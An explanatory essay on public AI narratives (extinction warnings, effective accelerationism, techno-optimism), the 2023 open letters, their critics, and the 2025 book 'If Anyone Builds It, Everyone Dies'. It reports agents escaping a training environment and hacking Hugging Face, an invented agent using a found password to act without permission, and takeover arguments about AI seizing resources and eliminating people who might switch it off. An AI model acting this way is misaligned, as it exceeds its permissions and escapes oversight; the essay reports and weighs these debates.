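# Public narratives about AI: extinction warnings, effective accelerationism and techno-optimism

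## The three narratives and how to compare them

Since 2022, most public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn on three narratives. A narrative here is a story about what AI is, whom to blame or thank for it, and what should happen next. One is a warning that AI may kill everyone, another is a demand that people build it faster, and the third is a promise that it will bring abundance. All three are older than ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, but before then they circulated mostly among researchers and in a few online communities. They now appear in newspapers, legislatures and election campaigns.

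### What each narrative claims

The *extinction warning* is the public claim that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. In the usual story, companies hand AI systems more and more work, the systems become more capable than the people supervising them, and eventually nobody can correct them or switch them off. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on these dangers, argued under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" that an AI could kill people without hating them, because people need scarce resources to survive and an AI could put the same resources to other uses. The warning reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" that it could wipe out humanity before 2030 or so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could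 kill us all?* (2026). His post had 164.8 million views, according to Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Critics cited in the same article reply that the scenario rests on enormous assumptions about future capabilities and distracts from harms people already suffer, such as scams and lost jobs. Opponents call those who expect extinction "doomers".

*Accelerationism* is the view that people should deliberately speed up technological and market change. Its best-known form in AI is effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in May 2022. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic account in The New Atlantis, concedes that e/acc is surer of its enemies than of its programme. Those enemies include the field of AI safety, the charity movement effective altruism, and "decels" (decelerationists). Accelerationists see paralysis as the serious danger, because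 a society too frightened to build never gets the benefits. They can still care about safety. A founder of the movement who posts as Bayeslord called work on making AI behave valuable "reliability engineering", and in the same post wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

The *promise of abundance* is that AI will end most or all scarcity by doing the research and labour that people now lack the time or skill to do. The journalist Jesse Singal writes in *Will AI Kill You?* that some theorists have long expected "a utopian age of peace and abundance". The promise rests on techno-optimism, the view that technology is the main source of human progress and solves more problems than it creates. Heads of AI companies are now among its most prominent advocates. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their claims but doesn't prove them false. American politics also has an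 "abundance" movement, but it mainly aims to clear institutional obstacles to housing, clean energy and science, and AI is not its main subject.

One person can hold two of these views at once, and many do. Leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023 and kept building it. It is consistent to expect both great benefits and great danger from AI, since a system able to cure most diseases would presumably also be able to cause great harm. Accelerationism fits easily with the promise of abundance, but someone may expect AI to cure most diseases and still want ten years of testing first. A person can even accept the extinction warning and still want to hurry, if they think a careless rival will otherwise build the dangerous system first.

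### Four terms

*Superintelligence* means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess program beats every human at chess but can do nothing else, while a superintelligence would also beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best contract lawyer at contract law. Singal admits that the word has no precise definition, though he thinks the industry is getting close to superintelligence.

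*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. This is difficult because instructions leave things out. A very capable system told to cut a city's air pollution as fast as possible could comply by shutting down the power stations, including those that supply the hospitals. In a real case with far lower stakes, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a training environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. According to Singal, the agents broke the law while single-mindedly pursuing a task, and OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face got in touch.

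*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Suppose one model helps engineers finish its successor in twelve months, the successor cuts the next round to six, and the one after that cuts it to three. Capability would then grow ever faster with no extra human effort. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already use AI systems for parts of AI research. The intervals would stop shrinking if each improvement were harder to find than the last, or if the work had to wait for computer chips and slow experiments.

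*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put his at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Unlike a surgeon's estimate of how many patients die of an operation, this figure can't be based on past cases, because nobody has a record of earlier civilisations that built superintelligence. The economics writer Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who calls 10 per cent "not unreasonable" and adds that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

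Estimates vary widely. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by Richard Hanania, reproduces a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median estimate for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10 per cent. A quarter of the researchers said 1 per cent or less, and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for scoring experts' predictions, is part of a project that tries to improve such estimates by also forecasting smaller disasters, which people can observe. According to Harford, the project's "AI forecasters" put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. The 2050 estimate is incompatible with Hubinger's. It should be higher than his, because a billion deaths is a much weaker condition than extinction and 2050 is a later deadline, but it is less than half as high.

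Numbers like these also change when people repeat them. Hubinger's deadline was "within the next decade", but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article gives it as "this decade", which cuts ten years to about four. A p(doom) means little unless the speaker defines doom, gives a date, and states whether they are assuming that somebody builds superintelligence.

### What a frame is

A narrative persuades partly through what it emphasises, which communication scholars call framing. To frame, Entman writes in *Framing* (1993), is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. In his account, frames define a problem, name its cause, judge it morally and recommend a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American news about foreign affairs. The problem was a foreign civil war, the cause was communist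 rebels, the moral judgement was that this was atheistic aggression, and the remedy was American support for the other side. A text need not perform all four functions, and a single sentence may perform several.

Entman illustrates the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme had a certain result. The other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain result when it was described as 200 people saved, but 22 per cent chose it when the same result was described as 400 people dead.

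What a frame omits can matter as much as what it emphasizes. Entman observes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's aggression, war now or sanctions now with war likely later, and treated negotiation as outside the range of respectable opinion. A debate over whether to halt AI or speed it up can exclude other remedies in the same way. A single word can also frame a debate. "Doomer" turns a claim about machines into a defect of temperament, and "decel" does much the same to a request for caution. But a frame may not influence readers, because they already have settled ideas, and only surveys and experiments can show whether a text changed anyone's mind.

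A reader can turn Entman's functions into four questions about any letter, speech or manifesto on AI: what is the problem, who or what caused it, who deserves blame or praise, and what should people do?

### One news item, three readings

In an invented news item, a software company sets an AI agent to work on a hospital's electricity bill. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old email, logs in, and moves the hospital to a cheaper supplier without asking anyone. The bill falls by 18 per cent, and no patient is harmed. The software company learns of the switch nine days later from the supplier that lost the contract.

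| | Extinction warning | Accelerationism | Promise of abundance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | An AI system took a password and acted on its own, and for nine days nobody noticed. | The hospital had overpaid for years, and the fuss may now keep such agents out of other hospitals. | Money that could pay for treatment goes on electricity. |
| Cause | Companies are racing to release systems that they cannot control. | Purchasing rules are slow, and alarmists frighten managers. | Staff have no time to hunt for savings. |
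| Moral judgement | The company gambled with patients' lives. | The builders did some good, and those who would ban the agent do harm. | The engineers deserve thanks, and the password was a fault in an early product. |
| Remedy | Stop building more capable agents until somebody can show that they stay under control. | Let more companies try, and fix faults as they appear. | Give every hospital such an agent, with better safeguards. |

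All three versions start from the same facts, but the extinction warning gives little weight to the 18 per cent, and the optimistic version gives little to the nine days. Each version also depends on a premise that the news item cannot establish. Someone who warns of extinction on the basis of one stolen password has to believe that far more capable systems will misbehave in the same way and that nobody will fix the problem in time. Accelerationists have to believe that mistakes will stay small enough to learn from, and optimists have to believe that savings of this sort add up to something like the end of scarcity. Most of the disagreement is about these premises rather than the hospital.

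### Before 2022

The warning and the promise have a common origin. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this remark in its timeline of early arguments about AI risk. Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good, a statistician, described how machines could outstrip us. An "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, would also surpass us at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

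Good (1966) opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper usually dated to 1965, with the optimistic claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people usually leave out this proviso when they quote him. In 1998 Good changed his mind. He wrote in a biographical note about himself that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines. He still thought one such machine would lead to an intelligence explosion, but he had changed his view of how it would end. His timetable was wrong. organism.earth's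 *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a collection of passages from the paper, includes his forecast that such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the warning its first widely read book-length treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Humans' one advantage is that they make the first move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who according to Singal began in the optimists' camp, had already gathered a following around the same ideas on blogs and internet forums.

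Accelerationism came out of philosophy. In the 1990s Nick Land belonged to a collective at Warwick University in England that, according to Spike Art Magazine, saw "techno-capitalism" as a positive feedback loop. In such a loop each change produces more change in the same direction, as when commerce pays for industry and industry enlarges commerce. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land argues that this process has no purpose beyond its own growth, and that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." Like those who warn of extinction, he describes a runaway process that nobody controls, but he mocks the idea that something must be done about it, so in Entman's terms he offers no remedy. E/acc kept Land's term, accelerationism, but put people back at the centre. Its founder, as The New Atlantis quotes him, wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are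 heroes", whereas Land thinks engineers have no more control than anyone else.

Techno-optimism was established in California well before anyone applied it to chatbots. In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995) described a creed that combined cybernetics, free-market economics and the libertarian side of the 1960s counterculture, with *Wired* magazine as its bible. Its followers believed that information technology would free the individual, that the power of the state would shrink, and that government attempts to interfere would backfire. Barbrook and Cameron opposed the creed, and parts of their essay are invective. Their best objection is that public money paid for much of early computing, and American defence contracts funded California's technology companies for decades. This history counts against the belief that markets deliver riches unaided, but not against the promise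 that technology enriches people. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023) note in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* that critics of Silicon Valley have used the label for almost 30 years.

The New Atlantis essay dates the collapse of the optimism to the 2016 American election, after which politicians and much of the public turned against the technology companies. Asparouhova interprets e/acc as growing out of engineers' wish to stop feeling ashamed of their work.

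### The cases by date

- May 2022: the pseudonymous "Beff Jezos" announces effective accelerationism on Twitter.
- March 2023: an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a pause of at least six months in developing AI more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, publishes a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- October 2023: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
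- November 2023: Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies with d/acc, a proposal to favour defensive and decentralising technologies.
- From 2024: heads of AI companies describe in essays the abundance that they expect.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- October 2025: a public statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
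- September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and AI companies themselves call for a slowdown.
- 2023 to 2026: governments and election campaigns take up the narratives, and critics reject both doom and utopia.

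## The two open letters of 2023

In the spring of 2023, two documents brought the extinction warning from specialist circles into the news. At the end of March, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute released a letter calling for a pause in AI development. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. Several prominent researchers signed both. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the second, largely because it did not call for a pause.

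### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and it blames an "out-of-control race" between AI companies. It then asks four questions, about machine-made propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the loss of control of civilisation. Each question invites the answer no, and a reader who has answered no three times will probably do so again. But the evidence behind the questions is very uneven. Machine-made propaganda already existed in 2023, whereas nobody had built, or knew how to build, a mind that could replace humanity.

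In the letter, the institute called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. Work on existing systems could continue. If the labs would not pause, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

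The institute also used OpenAI's own words against it. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast their computing power grew. The institute replied in the letter, "We agree. That point is now." This made it hard for OpenAI to object to anything but the timing.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They took advice from Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Elon Musk was the most famous signatory, and some people suspected him of trying to hold back OpenAI, which he had co-founded and then left. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called the suspicion "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no role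 in drafting the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. But the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

Counts of the signatures vary. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported over 1,100 on 29 March. Two days later Reuters reported more than 1,800, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000. The lower figures probably include only names that the institute had already checked. Somebody had shared the letter on social media before its release, and people had maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. In August 2026 the total was 31,810.

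The letter doesn't define "more powerful than GPT-4" or provide a method for verifying a pause. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute suggested limiting the computation used in a training run, which can at least be measured. It also conceded that the reforms on its list would take longer than six months. This was a weakness, because a lab that stopped in April could have resumed in October with most of them unfinished.

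### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says in one sentence that the world should treat "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, together with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its preamble is more than twice as long, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) points out. The center explains there that people find it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, and that it wants to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does, so a worried professor would no longer need to fear being the only one.

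More than 500 academics and industry leaders signed the statement, according to Time's profile of the Center for AI Safety's director, *Dan Hendrycks*. They included Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates, and the chief executives of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, and that Meta's leaders did not. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which was sensible after the trouble with the pause letter.

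The statement gives no reason to think that AI could kill everyone, so its only evidence is the names of its signatories. This evidence is weak because the experts had no past cases to go on, but it does show that the worry wasn't limited to cranks.

Hendrycks deliberately left remedies out of the May statement. The Columbia Journalism Review explained that the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it, and Hendrycks told The New York Times that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. The omission allowed people who opposed a pause to sign. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) listed Gates among those opponents in April, and he signed the statement in May. His positions were consistent, since a person can believe a danger is grave and still think a particular remedy is foolish.

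The head of an AI company could sign the statement without giving anything up, whereas agreeing to the pause meant delaying the company's next model. "Mitigating" could mean a treaty, a licence for powerful models, a research grant or the work of the company's own safety team, and each signatory could interpret it as they liked. This made the statement hard to act on, since a legislator could not tell from it which of these measures the signatories would support.

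The word "other" in the statement presupposes that extinction by AI is already one of the large risks. Pandemics and nuclear war are matters for governments and treaties, and few people would leave them to private companies, so the comparison suggests state action without proposing any. Hendrycks made the suggestion explicit in the press release, saying that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and that future AI needed the same effort. The release's headline went further than the statement by putting the risk "on scale with Nuclear War", since the signatories had endorsed a claim only about the risk's priority and not about its size.

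The statement's comparison of AI to pandemics and nuclear war fits badly in two respects. Epidemics and nuclear bombs have killed people, and researchers can study how, while the case for extinction by AI rested on arguments about systems that did not yet exist. An analogy can help show what response would fit a real danger, but it can't establish that the danger is real. The comparison also leaves out the role of companies. Most pandemics have no manufacturer and states wage nuclear war, but companies build AI, and the people running them were signing the statement. The pause letter had blamed those companies for racing. The letter performs all four of Entman's functions of a frame, whereas the statement defines a problem and calls it urgent but names neither a cause nor a remedy.

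The comparison leaves out climate change. In the online discussion of the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, some readers defended the omission by arguing that AI is more like nuclear and biological weapons, because fewer actors are involved and the danger is more sudden. Another reader thought that mentioning climate would have drawn attacks from both left and right.

### Harms already present

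Some of the sharpest replies to the pause letter came from researchers it cited. Its first footnote includes "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied on 31 March through the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group that Gebru founded. Their main charge was that talk of "powerful digital minds" turns attention to imaginary dangers while companies exploit workers, take other people's data and concentrate power. They also objected that the word "minds" shifts responsibility from the makers to the product: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They rejected the letter's closing hope that society would get "a chance to adapt", arguing that the race results from decisions companies make for profit and that regulation can change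 those decisions. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and to answer for what their systems produce.

They overstated one point when they wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". It contains a question about propaganda, a demand for watermarks and a complaint about "unelected tech leaders", which together touch two of the three harms on their list. It doesn't mention exploited workers or stolen data. They also didn't want decisions about AI left to Silicon Valley's executives or to academics who depend on its money, and wanted a say for artists, gig workers and the people who filter violent material out of AI systems for a living.

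Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher the letter cited, told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. According to Kahn, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected harm from ordinary mistakes by language models with internet access. He also suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate.

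The signatories answered that one can worry about both kinds of harm. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute listed bias, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among present harms, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. Tegmark told Reuters that citing a paper for one sentence doesn't imply that its authors endorse the letter. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio gave reasons for signing that were similar to the critics' arguments. He wrote that machines that can pass for people could manipulate voters, and that powerful tools could end up in very few hands. He also wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and distanced himself from longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions. Much of his disagreement with the critics was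 therefore about which harms to emphasize and whom to side with. Both sides also spoke confidently in 2023 about the separate question of whether talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms, and researchers have since run experiments on it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also asked in its headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy. On the technology forum Hacker News, the most common objection was that the companies were seeking regulatory capture, through rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Supporters replied that most signatories were academics with no product to protect. This is a good answer for the academics, but it doesn't address what Altman or Amodei hoped to gain. Critics later developed the charge at length.

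### LeCun and Ng: too far off to matter

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, denied that the danger was plausible. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* transcribes their public conversation in early April. Ng summarized their case in his newsletter, *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage* (2023), arguing that the letter's premises were sensationalist, that a pause was unworkable without governments, and that even a successful pause would slow valuable work while doing little good.

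LeCun gave two reasons for doubting the premises. The first was that humans want to dominate because they are a social species, and designers need not build that motive into a machine. The second was that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would surely be clever enough to give it good objectives. The first argument doesn't answer the Singularity Institute's version of the warning, which is about an indifferent AI rather than a malicious one. The second depends on alignment turning out to be easy. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is some evidence against that, but OpenAI's agents were far from superintelligent and did little damage, so LeCun could still be right.

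LeCun and Ng disagreed with the signatories mainly about timing. LeCun had "no question" that machines would surpass humans in every domain within a few decades. But he said the systems of 2023 understood the world very superficially, and he compared safety work on superintelligence to designing seat belts before anyone has invented the car. Ng imagined that getting there would take perhaps 50 years, so a six-month delay at the start would make no difference. The Future of Life Institute knew of no law of nature preventing human-level AI and assumed it would come "sooner than many expected", but admitted that it might be wrong.

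The institute and Ng also disagreed about precedent. The institute cited the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Ng thought those rules wise because a virus can escape from a laboratory and infect people. An AI that escaped would also have to outwit billions of people, which he called implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to pause dangerous work, but it doesn't show that AI was dangerous in the same way. Pausing was also easier for those scientists because, unlike AI companies, they weren't racing each other to sell a product.

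Ng had the stronger argument on enforcement. He said that competing labs would not slow down voluntarily, and that a government ban would be "terrible innovation policy". The institute replied that companies might privately welcome a pause, because each kept going for fear of the others, and Bengio suspected the same. That may well have been true, but a company that wants everyone to stop still won't stop unless it can see that the others have, and the letter offered no way to check.

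### Yudkowsky: six months is too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the pause letter asked for too little, in a Time magazine article of 29 March titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*. He argued that today's AI took more than 60 years to develop, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. Engineers in other fields can learn from failures, but he thought a failure with superhuman AI would kill everyone. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. He wrote that they should also "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear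 war.

Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal divided even people who shared his fears. One reader in an effective altruist discussion said the plan makes sense for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99 per cent, as he believed Yudkowsky did, but is "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20. Defenders replied that states already treat the spread of nuclear weapons in much the same way, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, which did not start a war. But Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China could. The plan therefore depends on both a very high p(doom) and the belief that a threat of force would make countries comply rather than go to war.

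Yudkowsky and Ng agreed, for opposite reasons, that a six-month pause would achieve little. The institute hoped that a short pause would build the political will for reforms that would take longer. Bengio compared the push for a pause to climate policy, arguing that past failures are no reason to give up and that each step in the right direction helps.

### What followed

The Financial Times, *Wired* and The New York Times covered the pause letter within days. In the same week, an advocacy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models. Yudkowsky's article came up at a White House press briefing. At the end of May, after the statement, a reporter raised the question there again, and the newsletter *AI #14* noted with satisfaction that "no one laughed" this time.

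On 16 May, between the two letters, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee and proposed that the government license the most powerful models. In November Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction or catastrophe, and the fourth covered risks to democracy, civil rights and equality. The letters only partly explain this political attention. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and Hinton had left Google in early May to warn about it.

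Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted at the end of May that nobody had yet put the moratorium into effect, and nobody did later. Around the same time, reports appeared that Musk, who had signed the call for a pause, would found an AI company. It became xAI, and Hendrycks became its safety adviser.

### Was a pause in 2023 a good idea?

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but he wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense". He judged a pause by what people could have done with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying alignment on them was like studying "the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He argued that researchers could now use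 an extra year well because today's models do misbehave in interesting ways. LeCun's remark about seat belts rests on the same idea, that safety engineers need something to work on.

This is a strong argument about laboratory research, but the institute wanted the pause mostly for other purposes. A government doesn't need a deceptive model to set up a regulator, write a liability law, train auditors or start tracking large computing clusters. The institute's newsletter gave its key message as "Our societies need time to adapt", and Russell said in the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about* that the pause was meant to let regulation catch up. The signatories had answered Amodei's question three years before he asked it. He now accepts part of their answer, since he writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that more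 time for public deliberation would be good, which was just as true in 2023.

Amodei could reply that six months would not have been enough. The European Union took more than three years over its AI Act, and the institute itself expected its reforms to outlast the pause. Also, if governments had stopped the labs in 2023 and nothing bad had happened for several years, they might have been less willing to listen to warnings in 2026, when by Amodei's account there was more to learn from a delay. But these are only arguments against relying on a single short pause. Governments could have started work on the regulators and auditors in 2023 whether or not the labs stopped training.

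## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the call to prohibit superintelligence

In his 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky asserted that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but he had little room to explain why. He and Nate Soares gave the full argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, and Soares is its president (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

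The book's central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with no better understanding of AI than people have now, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare, a website on law and national security). The argument for this has five premises.

### AI systems are grown rather than designed

Engineers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by arranging billions of numbers into a long chain of simple calculations. The numbers are random at first. The model predicts the next word of a text, and a training procedure shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can draft a legal brief, but no engineer programmed that ability, and nobody can fully explain what the individual numbers do. Yudkowsky and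 Soares therefore call such systems "grown, not crafted". If a chatbot threatens a user, its makers have no design drawings to check, as the designers of a sagging bridge would, and mostly they can only train it more.

Few AI researchers would dispute this description, but they disagree about how much it matters. Farmers bred docile cattle for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, so people can evidently shape behaviour without understanding what produces it. Researchers have also begun to trace what some groups of numbers inside a model do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that being able to see a problem doesn't mean being able to fix it. An engineer who caught a model planning to deceive its users would know that something was wrong, but not how to make a model without such plans. The comparison with cattle is also limited, because cattle were never smarter than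 the farmers who bred them.

### Training does not reliably fix what they want

Training rewards a system for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Nobody who watched early humans eating fruit would have predicted that. Similarly, a system that a company trains to be helpful could end up with a goal that merely coincided with helpfulness during training. The difference might show only once the system had new options.

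Unlike evolution, which can't look ahead, engineers can inspect a result, compare it with what they wanted and train again. They also train their systems on human writing, which is full of human values, and today's chatbots behave decently most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares don't find this reassuring, because they expect the serious trouble to come from much more capable systems. Their reply is open to the complaint in the title of an essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. If good behaviour today is no evidence against the premise, it is hard to say what would be. The complaint is fair, although the three essayists have an interest in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world.

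People can already check one of the premise's predictions, that AI systems will do things their makers never intended. Singal reports that the agents that escaped in July 2026 hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure as well as Hugging Face, and coordinated in ways OpenAI had not anticipated. The L.A. Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that in such episodes the human handlers encouraged the behaviour and then failed to supervise it. Both accounts can be true. The July escape is good evidence that training failed to make the agents respect limits, but much weaker evidence that they had goals of their own, because they were pursuing a task that people had given them.

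Another objection is that a machine doesn't want anything. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Stockfish, a chess program, and say that whether it "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* calls this an evasion, because whether an AI really wants things affects what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger position on Stockfish, which will beat you whether or not it has desires. But Stockfish never tries to influence anything beyond the chessboard. Their argument depends on a system that persistently pursues an outcome across the whole world and works around obstacles. Such a system needn't be conscious, but it would be very different from a chess program.

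### A superintelligence would take what people need

Most ambitious goals are easier to achieve with more energy, more materials and more computers. An AI whose only goal was to prove theorems could use every power station on Earth, and it would compete with people for electricity, land and sunlight. It would also have a reason to get rid of people even if it didn't need their resources, because they might switch it off or build a rival.

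Some critics think that a superintelligence would give up very little by leaving humans alone, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky has replied that a man with $170 billion won't give you $77 just because it is a tiny share of his fortune; he would need some reason to care about you. Other critics appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, and it assumes that the stronger one can't simply take what it wants. Horses kept some comparative advantage after cars arrived, but most of them still lost their work and the land they grazed on.

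The premise is more vulnerable on what the goals would be like. Many goals have an end point. An agent told to find a cheaper electricity contract, for example, is finished when it has found one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a mind nobody designed would have a tangle of goals, at least one of which would probably have no end point. That is plausible, but it is a guess about minds that don't exist yet, and existing systems provide little evidence about it.

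### Humans would lose

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks readers to imagine Aztecs watching the first Spanish ships arrive, unable to guess that the strangers carried sticks that killed at a distance. Someone playing the chess engine Stockfish is in a similar position, because they can predict that they will lose but not which moves will beat them. The Argument's mixed review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, calls the claim that a superintelligence could kill us the strongest step in the book, but argues that later premises are left undefended.

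According to the L.A. Times, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They wrote that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that all three methods would require human action and that an attacker would still have to overcome "significant constraints". Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that RAND examined the weapons that humans know about, as an Aztec general might have examined spears. Because their position relies on methods that humans don't know about, it is hard to refute or to support with evidence.

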